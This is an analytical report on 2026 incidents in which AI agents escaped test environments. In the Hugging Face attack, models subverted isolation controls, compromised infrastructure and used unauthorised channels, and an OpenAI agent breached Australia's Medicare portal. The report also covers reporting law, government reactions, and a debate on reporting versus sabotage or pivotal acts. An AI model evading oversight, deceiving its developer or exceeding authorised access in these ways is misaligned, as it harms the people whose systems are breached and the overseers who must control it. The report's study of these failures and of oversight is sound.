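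### Did California's law require a report?

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, though a lawyer could argue that it did. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported any of these.

The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of its research infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels. So the models clearly subverted OpenAI's controls.

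It is less clear that the models deceived anyone, because breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily mislead the people who built it. Their use of unauthorised channels is better evidence of deception, particularly if they did it to avoid being seen. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests designed to elicit deception, because this test measured hacking ability. But the Attorney General would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the models were trying to get a high test score and took nothing that could kill anyone.

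If the deception provision applied, OpenAI's 15 days to report ended around 4 August. The company had told the public in a blog post two weeks earlier, but that didn't count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 keeps these reports out of the public records, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

### The email to a public inbox

On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had assigned to research public spending on medicine got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

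OpenAI found the June breach of the Medicare web portal on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company had begun an extensive review of its models' behaviour after the July attacks. The Australian government might therefore never have heard about the breach if Hugging Face had not caught the agents in July.

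OpenAI then waited 30 days before writing to the Australian agency. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the victim's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as companies are expected to do under the EU's code of practice, with a first report within days.

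OpenAI also had a chance to tell a minister in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. Either Altman knew about the breach by then and missed an easy opportunity to mention it, or OpenAI's own chief executive still hadn't heard about a break-in at a government agency after about three weeks.

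### Nine days inside the government

Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages show that the Australian government lost time too. A minister released them to parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened after OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

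The email arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check, almost 36 hours later. They began to verify the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. According to TechRadar, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

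98 days passed between the breach and the announcement. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, then spent 30 investigating it. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and five more to reach the public. The documents also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves.

Albanese had good reason to complain about OpenAI's choice of inbox. But the staff who read the email had little reason to telephone his office at once, because it described a "security vulnerability", which is what that inbox is for. An employee reporting a dangerous model could have the same trouble if she writes to a general address and describes a technical flaw. The first reader will probably treat it as one, and her name will carry less weight than OpenAI's.

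Officials' early public statements were also incomplete. In September Marles said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". But the later timeline shows that before it turned to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### What Australia did about it

Australia responded more fully than any other government. It set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and, on 24 September, ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) required the review to examine whether reporting duties, information sharing and existing criminal offences were adequate for incidents involving AI.

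A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI at a hearing on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry for the agents' access to government websites. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that month that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. They acknowledged that disclosure was at their own discretion, which means OpenAI had told the Australian government voluntarily.

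On 10 November, less than seven weeks after ordering the review, the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from. The question is fair because the review's plans for testing and investigation both depend on such people.

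These plans were less settled than some headlines suggested. Under the recommendations, the government would "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time, and the necessary legislation won't reach parliament until 2027. Albanese has said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require companies to notify the government properly, but he has not said how quickly they would have to do so. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

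It is hard to prosecute a developer for what its agent does, because a prosecutor has to show that somebody at the company meant the harm to happen. The review suggests an offence of "failure to prevent" that would remove this requirement. A company that developed a model could be guilty if the model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

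The review also suggests protecting companies that report promptly, much as Australia already limits how officials may use some information about cyberattacks. This would encourage disclosure, but the protection would need to cover only the report, so that a company could still be punished for ignoring warnings before the damage.

The police did less than ministers had implied they might. In September Albanese said the investigation would consider whether to refer the breach to police, and Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The breach was widely known by then. A criminal case might well have failed for lack of intent, but police could have examined that question if a minister or the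 agency had filed a report.

The same HeadTopics article states that the agent broke no current law. When a journalist asked Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had not been charged, he gave no direct answer. He also avoided saying whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

### The earlier break-ins by Claude and Gemini models

The Hugging Face attack began last of the four break-in cases but became public first. Anthropic's earliest breach took place in April. The company disclosed three breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. It later found a fourth.

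A Google Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but this was not confirmed until September. Anthropic's first breach was earlier, although bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report, repeats a claim that the Gemini incident was the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems.

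This order matters because each developer could have learned from the others. All three ran tests in which models were supposed to stay away from real targets, and at each company models reached one. If a regulator had heard about the April breach that month, it could have told other developers to check their test environments, possibly before the attack on Hugging Face in July. But Anthropic would have had to notice the breach at the time, so a reporting rule would have needed a monitoring rule alongside it.

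More disclosures followed in the autumn. ITPro reports that OpenAI revealed six other cases of misbehaving agents about a week before the Medicare announcement. In October Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded by demanding that companies report incidents immediately.

### Did any employee report first?

No employee is known to have been the first to report any of these incidents to an authority. The victim raised the alarm in the Hugging Face case, and the developer involved sent each known notice to an authority. An employee could still have reported first in confidence. The California Attorney General won't publish his first summary of staff reports until 2027, and the EU's AI Office lets insiders write anonymously.

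The absence has ordinary explanations. For most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, nobody had noticed the incidents, so nobody could have reported them. An employee could have written to the Australian government during the 30 days when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. But California's SB 53 would not have protected her, because the breach was far from catastrophic and the law's list of recipients does not include foreign governments.

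OpenAI admitted that it had failed to act on some of the warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so staff may have seen them. An employee who recognised what they meant could have gone to the Attorney General, but only with reasonable cause to believe that models escaping a test posed a danger to more than 50 people. Before July, that would have seemed a large claim to make about odd behaviour in a research environment.

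According to Lau and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Such a letter can influence legislators, but investigators can't learn from it which model to examine or which records to request.

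### Inquiries in Washington

American legislators proposed laws within days of OpenAI's announcement, though they had probably started work earlier. Senator Warner introduced his incident-tracking bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, so he is very unlikely to have written it in response. The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later.

On 31 July a group of watchdog organisations and experts asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In early September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into the company over the attack. Hawley will lose the powers of the majority in January 2027, and his inquiry may then depend on whether a Democratic chair wants to continue it.

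Democrats and outside groups have said their oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting. Both the oversight and the bill would concern future incidents as much as those of 2026.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was probably not a response to the summer's break-ins, though they may have given the FTC more to ask about. FTC investigations normally stay confidential until the commission sues or reaches a settlement, so its silence would not mean it has dropped the matter.

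In Europe, the Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack.

### When the companies paused

The companies imposed their first restrictions before any of the new inquiries began. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. It had also tightened controls on its infrastructure, which it said would slow its research.

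Larger pauses followed in August. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

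In late September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

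By this time OpenAI was under more official pressure. Hawley had opened his inquiry, and Albanese had announced the Medicare breach a day or so before news of the wider pause. Given the timing, OpenAI may have been responding to governments, but the 20 September incident would have been reason enough on its own. Official pressure is a weaker explanation for the August pauses, because members of Congress had by then sent letters and introduced bills but had not compelled either company to do anything.

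### Did disclosure bring the companies under control?

The favourable reading is that openness worked even without a strong law. Hugging Face's announcement led to OpenAI's within five days, and OpenAI's review then uncovered the Medicare breach. Anthropic published its own breaches nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. Within seven weeks of the first announcement, both companies had paused some of their work, a real disadvantage in a competitive industry. Australia was planning a regulator about seven weeks after it announced a breach. Most regulators would take longer than that to finish an investigation, let alone enforce its result.

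Critics can answer that the companies controlled every important decision. OpenAI set the dates for the outside review, chose when to tell Australia and decided how long its pauses would last. It restarted its largest training run two days after publishing the report on its own failures and more than a week before Hawley's inquiry became public. No US authority had clear legal power to make OpenAI get approval first. Less than a month later, another agent got around its restrictions, and OpenAI had to pause again. The later incident may have involved different training, so it doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, but no independent body with the power to block the restart had checked whether the new safeguards were good enough.

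The critics are more persuasive about who was in control, but they sometimes underrate what publicity achieved. OpenAI's leaders knew that further break-ins could bring lawsuits and tougher laws, which probably made caution easier to justify inside the company. But publicity can restrain a developer only after an incident becomes public. The July incident became public because the agents attacked a technology company that was watching its servers closely. When they entered a government portal in June, nobody in Australia noticed. The employee's model has not yet broken into anything, so she cannot rely on a victim to report it.

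## Would acting alone do better than reporting?

Acting alone would probably do worse than reporting for almost anyone who could try it. One person can rarely stop an AI model permanently, and sabotaging a harmless model does far more damage than reporting one. The more serious argument for acting alone is about a developer whose AI is powerful enough to stop every other AI project in the world. It assumes that governments will not act even after clear warnings, and that such a developer could succeed where governments had failed.

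### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the idea of a pivotal act well known. Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI safety, wrote in 2022 that he had heard the same argument for one from dozens of people. It uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In Critch's summary, the argument has three steps:

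1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

The second step explains why good behaviour by one developer would not be enough. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) argues that a safe AI does not reduce the risk of extinction if it does nothing about other people's projects. Supporters of a pivotal act also want it to be narrow, because developers who choose one specific task in advance don't have to trust their AI to decide what is best for humanity.

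A fire brigade has legal authority to put out a fire before anyone holds a vote, and its crew can usually see whether a house is burning. Some supporters of acting alone compare the developer to a fire brigade, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the developer lacks that authority, and two AI developers could each sincerely believe that the other's project was the dangerous one.

### Critch's reply

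Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say the world, rather than the first group, lets other projects continue. The conclusion then no longer follows, because someone other than the first developer could stop those projects. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

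He also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A developer that meant to shut down its rivals by force would have to hire people who could tolerate being very hostile toward the rest of the world. Other institutions would distrust the company and refuse to cooperate with it. As it grew, its own staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Whoever controlled the technology would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

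Rivals would also hear of the plan, if only from people who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, which would give them a reason to race harder and take more risks. The plan could therefore increase the risk of the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Insiders who sabotage their employers could cause similar harm on a smaller scale. A developer that expected sabotage would let fewer people see its test results, so fewer people would know enough to report a danger.

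### Who should hold the emergency tools

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware quickly and without hurting people, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. But he objects to AI developers building these tools for use against each other.

One practical reason he gives is that a developer that let its AGI plan or carry out an attack on other people's property would be relying on a system that might be deceiving it. Every developer would also have a conflict of interest, since it would gain commercially from shutting down its competitors. Public officials may also have bad motives, but courts and elections give other people some means of correcting them.

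The shutdown bills before Congress follow the same division, because they would give the decision to a cabinet secretary. Neither bill would let the secretary disable hardware in another country, so both are far more modest than what Critch had in mind. Yudkowsky thought even the general idea was unrealistic. He told Critch to get the world to ban gain-of-function research first, which ought to be much simpler.

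### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, developed that comparison in his comments on Critch's argument. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, such as more contagious, to learn how it might evolve and how to prepare. Wentworth pointed out that the world had seen frightening demonstrations of this research and had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but had not banned it.

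He thought a ban on dangerous AI would be harder still, because people know what a plague looks like and why they should fear it, whereas the most important problems with AI are difficult to notice. AI companies also have an enormous economic incentive to continue, while nobody makes a fortune from gain-of-function research. If demonstrations had failed with gain-of-function research, Critch needed to explain why they would work with AI.

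Wentworth also accused Critch of listing the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with those of the alternative. In his view, aiming for a unilateral act makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for the hostility it would provoke. If, for illustration, a unilateral plan had a 10% chance of preventing extinction and an agreement among governments had a 0.1% chance, someone who accepted those numbers would see distrust and fear as minor drawbacks by comparison.

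Critch answered that nobody can separate an act from the years of preparation that lead up to it. That is true, but it doesn't supply the comparison Wentworth asked for. Wentworth didn't supply it either, since he asserted that acting alone was far more likely to succeed without giving evidence for the size of the difference.

### Did demonstrations lead to a ban on gain-of-function research?

US policy since 2014 partly supports Wentworth. The government has restricted the research several times, but it has never banned it outright.

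| Date | What happened | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Researchers halted work on the H5N1 bird flu virus for about a year | Work on other pathogens |
| October 2014 | The government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS | Privately funded work |
| December 2017 | The government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals individually | Funded work that passed review |
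| May 2024 | The White House published a broader oversight policy, to start a year later | The policy never took effect |
| May 2025 | President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and a suspension of federal funding | Privately funded work |
| July 2026 | The government banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Privately funded work, and borderline work that passes review |

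Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that two groups had made H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the news prompted the 2012 moratorium. A funding pause followed in 2014. According to HHS, the federal health department, it covered experiments that would make the three viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals.

Later progress was slow. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy when Trump's order came, one day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House then missed its own deadline for a replacement by more than ten months. While it was overdue, Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised on the new policy, as seeing no practical reason for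 the delay.

Even the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not ban the research. According to a footnote, stopping all of it would require further legislation. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though they could lose future federal funding if they don't. Researchers can still get federal money for potentially dangerous work if an independent body concludes that it doesn't meet the policy's definition of high-risk research.

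Wentworth was therefore right in 2022, when the funding pause had been over for more than four years. His objection is weaker now but remains valid, because an American laboratory with private money can still do much of this work more than 14 years after the ferret experiments became public. The demonstration also wasn't the only cause of the 2026 policy. The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory probably contributed a good deal.

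The history is an imperfect guide to AI. Governments fund much of the research on pathogens and can restrict it by withholding money, but this would have little effect on an AI developer with private investors. On the other hand, training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford, so a ban would be easier to enforce than one on small laboratories. Finding the political will for a ban is harder than enforcing it. Experts also still disagree about restricting pathogen research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American microbiologists' society thinks the new policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

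The policy's requirement to stop and report would be useful for AI. A scientist who realises that a federally funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. California's SB 53 requires developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours, but it doesn't require them to stop.

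After a year in which governments had paid more attention to AI, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, though he still did not expect a ban. The American order of June 2026, which took two models out of public use within hours, is further evidence against his prediction. But the order affected one company for 18 days, and he was asking how governments would jointly stop dangerous AI everywhere.

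### What would happen after a pivotal act?

One participant in the discussion of Critch's argument asked what a developer would do after disabling every advanced AI chip in the world. Every government would treat the developer as an enemy. Unless the developer could defend itself against their armed forces, they would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories, and the race would resume in a more hostile world.

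Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough, because a true pivotal act would have to prevent anyone from making new ones. He suggested that some methods, such as mass persuasion, might avoid provoking governments, but he did not offer them as realistic plans.

This is a serious problem for the argument. A pivotal act was attractive because a limited AI could perform it before anyone knew how to build a fully trustworthy one. But if the developer must hold off every government indefinitely, it needs an AI that can dominate the world without harming it. Such an AI is hardly easier to build than a fully trustworthy one, and the developer would have become an unelected world government.

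A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* objected that regulation also needs lasting power, and that a regime strong enough to prevent all unauthorised AI forever might be impossible to remove if it turned tyrannical. Another commenter thought neither a regulator nor a developer would need such control, because trustworthy AI with a large lead could protect people against later, dangerous systems without attacking anyone. Regulation does carry a risk of tyranny, but voters can change the people who run a regulator and judges can limit its powers, while neither could do much about a developer that had defeated the world's governments.

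If an employee disabled her own company's model, her colleagues would probably restore it from a saved copy, and she would no longer work there.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when many people can each take an action alone, whoever thinks most highly of it decides whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value. Their example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

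The curse arises even when everyone has good intentions. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for all and nobody is biased for or against acting, but people make honest errors in different directions. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

If N people each have an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose 20 people at a developer could each take some drastic step against a model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it justified. The probability that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one acts.

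Each member of a larger group needs to be far more reliable. If 1,000 people had the necessary access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of mistakenly acting alone, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. But colleagues see the same test results and talk to each other, so their errors will often coincide. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrongful act would be only 5%. Nobody has measured the figure for a real team, but it lies between 5% and 64%.

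### What changes when an authority must approve

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to lift the curse. One is to defer to existing institutions, including laws, that prevent people from acting alone. People may still believe the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

Suppose the 20 people must ask one authority for permission, and it wrongly approves a harmful act one time in ten. The chance of a wrongful act falls from 64% to about 6%, because both a person and the authority must make the same mistake. This assumes the authority decides once and judges independently. If it considered each request separately, the figure would be closer to 10%. If misleading evidence fooled it half the time, the figure would be 32%.

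The same authority may also reject true warnings. If it rejects four in ten, then four in ten real dangers continue even when someone reports them perfectly. For years, regulators failed to act on Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff. The 6% figure measures only one kind of error, so it can't show by itself that asking permission is better.

Requiring more approvals makes it more likely that a dangerous model won't be stopped. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If five officials must all agree to stop a model, and each independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, they will fail to stop a dangerous one in 41% of cases. If any one of them could stop a model alone, they would wrongly stop harmless ones at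 the same rate. Legislators have to choose between these risks, and the better choice depends on which mistake is easier to undo.

Deferring to national law also has a limit for AI, because without an international rule, the country with the most favourable view of a risky project is the most likely to allow it. The unilateralist's curse then applies to governments instead of individuals.

The curse also applies to reporting. If each of the 20 employees has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless model for a dangerous one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them sends a false report. But the curse matters less when the first person to act only asks somebody else to look. A false report may take up a week of an investigator's time, while mistaken sabotage could destroy months of work or hurt people who depend on the system.

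### Would careful people avoid the curse?

People who knew about the curse could allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the main result about the curse applies to people who simply follow their own judgement. A more careful person would notice that her choice matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably seen reasons not to act, so she should trust her own impression less.

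This reasoning can't lead everyone to hold back every time. If nobody ever acted, she could learn nothing from other people's inaction about what they had seen, and she could go back to trusting her own impression. Instead, people with a favourable impression should act only some of the time. If there are 15 people, each right three times out of four, and the act is equally likely to be good or bad, each person with a favourable impression should act about 15% of the time. The table applies the essay's formulas to that case.

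| How the 15 people decide | Chance that someone acts when it would do harm | Chance that nobody acts when it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each allows for what the others probably think | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Very few people would calculate a probability of acting and then stick to it. Voting is simpler and far more accurate, although it requires the group to share their views. An employee could get some of the same benefit by asking a few trusted colleagues what they think of the test results before she acts.

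*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that people already conform too much, because societies punish dissenters and groups reward loyalty. Its examples of good unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule of conformity might not have improved history, but they add that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones.

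The objection is a good reason not to condemn every act of defiance, but it does little to justify destroying or leaking a model. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and a mistake would harm many people who never heard of the dispute. Even according to the essay, some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, is a harder case because he disclosed information rather than destroying anything. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have supported him. Reporting to a regulator similarly gives people outside an AI company a say, which helps an employee whose colleagues may have financial reasons to carry on.

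### Yudkowsky's case against unlawful force

Yudkowsky, whose earlier work inspired much of the talk about pivotal acts, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that unlawful violence against AI companies could not work. He published it after the attack on Sam Altman's home. He still expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, so his rejection of violence is more persuasive than the same view from someone who thinks the danger is small.

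He argues that any person or company that stopped developing AI would be replaced. If a company's chief executive tried to close its AI laboratory, the owners would dismiss him and appoint somebody else. If one researcher stopped work, progress would continue because somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. If a company disappeared, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought, because manufacturers already sell every AI chip they can make.

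Partial success helps in some causes. Preventing one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves the world a little cooler than it would otherwise be. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different, because shutting down 5% of the research would only slightly delay the same outcome, not save 5% of the people.

He therefore wants an international treaty that would confine the most powerful AI chips to a limited number of supervised data centres. The treaty would also rely on force, and he accepts that countries might have to enforce it by military means. The difference, in his view, is that people can avoid punishment by learning what the law forbids and obeying it, but they have no such way to avoid attacks by frightened strangers.

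Yudkowsky also says that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones, especially in countries with working police forces. Readers of the essay disputed this. One who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40% confident that it backfires. Another suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on who is right, because even an attack that won public sympathy would leave the other companies running.

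Yudkowsky's argument is weakest on delay. He gives almost no weight to a six-month delay, which could be valuable if governments were close to a treaty. But one person's sabotage is unlikely to delay the whole industry for nearly that long, and it could make governments less willing to listen to people who share the attacker's fears.

### Does the argument also count against reporting one company?

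Yudkowsky says that other developers would carry on even if a government ruined one AI company. If an employee's report led the authorities to close her employer, the others could hire its researchers and buy its chips. Someone who fears only the eventual arrival of superhuman AI should therefore expect little from a report that affects a single company.

However, the employee may fear a more limited harm. If her model is likely to break into a hospital's computers next month, stopping that model protects the hospital, whatever other companies do next year. Sabotage could prevent the same harm if it worked, so both reporting and sabotage are more useful here than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

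A report gives officials evidence they can use to write rules for every company and to ask other developers whether their models behave the same way. Australia's plan for a regulator grew out of one agent's breach of one portal. Sabotage usually directs attention to the saboteur, and the developer can present itself as the victim. Sabotage may also ruin a later report, because officials would trust the saboteur less and the evidence might be gone.

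A national rule would not bind developers in other countries. A report could therefore make at best a small contribution to the worldwide agreement that Yudkowsky wants, but an attack on one company would contribute nothing to it.

One reader objected that governments can be as unpredictable as vigilantes, citing the English Civil War, in which Parliament used force against a king who had broken the country's own rules. The American order of June 2026 shows that the worry applies to AI, because Anthropic could not have learned in advance that a jailbreak would lead to an export ban. The order was a poor example of lawful force by Yudkowsky's own standard. The objection is a reason to give officials clearer rules, but a lone attacker would still be unpredictable.

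### Comparing the two courses

Similar versions of the four conditions for a report to work also apply to acting alone, but one person has to do everything. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works. Each assumes that the danger is real and that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | The employee reports | The employee acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who knows about the danger does something | 100% | 100% |
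| The person who decides understands the evidence | 60% | 90% |
| That person can stop the model and keep it stopped | 50% | 10% |
| That person acts in time | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 15% | 8.1% |

The first row is 100% in both columns because she has already decided to act. She understands the evidence better than an official would, and she doesn't have to wait for anyone. But she has little power to keep the model stopped, which outweighs these advantages.

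The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Reporting works | Acting alone works |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities can stop the model only 25% of the time | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Authorities can stop the model 90% of the time | 27% | 8.1% |
| The employee can stop the model for good 50% of the time | 15% | 40.5% |

The first row may be closest to the law in December 2026, since American and European authorities lack a clear power to halt training. In that row, acting alone and reporting are about equally likely to work, and both usually fail.

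Reporting is clearly better than acting alone, because the employee could be wrong about the danger. Suppose 100 employees are in her position and half of them are mistaken. Whether they all report or all act alone, they prevent about four disasters. Reporting would also cause 50 needless inquiries, but acting alone would mean attacking 50 harmless models.

The result reverses in the last row, where reporting would prevent seven or eight of the 50 real disasters and acting alone would prevent about 20. Acting alone would therefore prevent about 13 more disasters but lead to 50 needless attacks, so it would do better if one disaster were more than about four times as bad as one needless attack. Almost everyone would agree that human extinction is that much worse. When the stakes are that high, the risk of false alarms isn't enough to rule out acting alone, unless a mistaken attack could itself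 cause a catastrophe, as a pivotal act might by starting a war.

The comparison depends mainly on how likely a person acting alone is to stop the danger permanently. Supporters of a pivotal act assume an AI powerful enough to make that possible. An employee has no such AI. Her employer keeps copies of the model and other companies are training similar ones, so her chance of success is probably below 10%. For an outsider who attacks an executive's home, the chance is close to zero.

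## What may a person do if the authorities do not act?

If the authorities ignore a credible report, the person who made it can turn to another regulator, a legislator, the press or a court, and can refuse to continue the work. Many philosophers would defend a minor, open and non-violent breach of the law once lawful steps have failed, but courts may well punish it. Leading campaigners on AI risk reject violence, although some critics say the campaigners' beliefs logically lead to it.

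Suppose the employee reported her model to the California Attorney General, with dates and the names of colleagues who saw the results. Three months later she has heard nothing and the training continues. The Attorney General doesn't have to reply, so the silence doesn't prove that nobody is acting. EU rules normally give authorities three months to respond, and that is a sensible time to wait elsewhere too, unless the danger seems likely to come sooner.

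### The lawful steps that remain

| Step | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another regulator or jurisdiction | An official with different powers or priorities | The law may not protect a report to that body |
| A legislator | Public questions, and a subpoena if a committee takes an interest | Nobody has to read the report |
| The press | Pressure on the developer and on the authority that ignored her | A breach of her confidentiality agreement, with little protection in the US |
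| Refusing the work | Managers have to replace her or reconsider | Dismissal |
| Resigning with a public statement | Freedom to speak, and evidence that she is sincere | Loss of income and of access to the evidence |
| A collective letter | Proof that she is not alone | Too little detail for an investigator |
| Litigation | A judge who has to rule, and orders to produce documents | High costs, long delays and defeat on a technicality |

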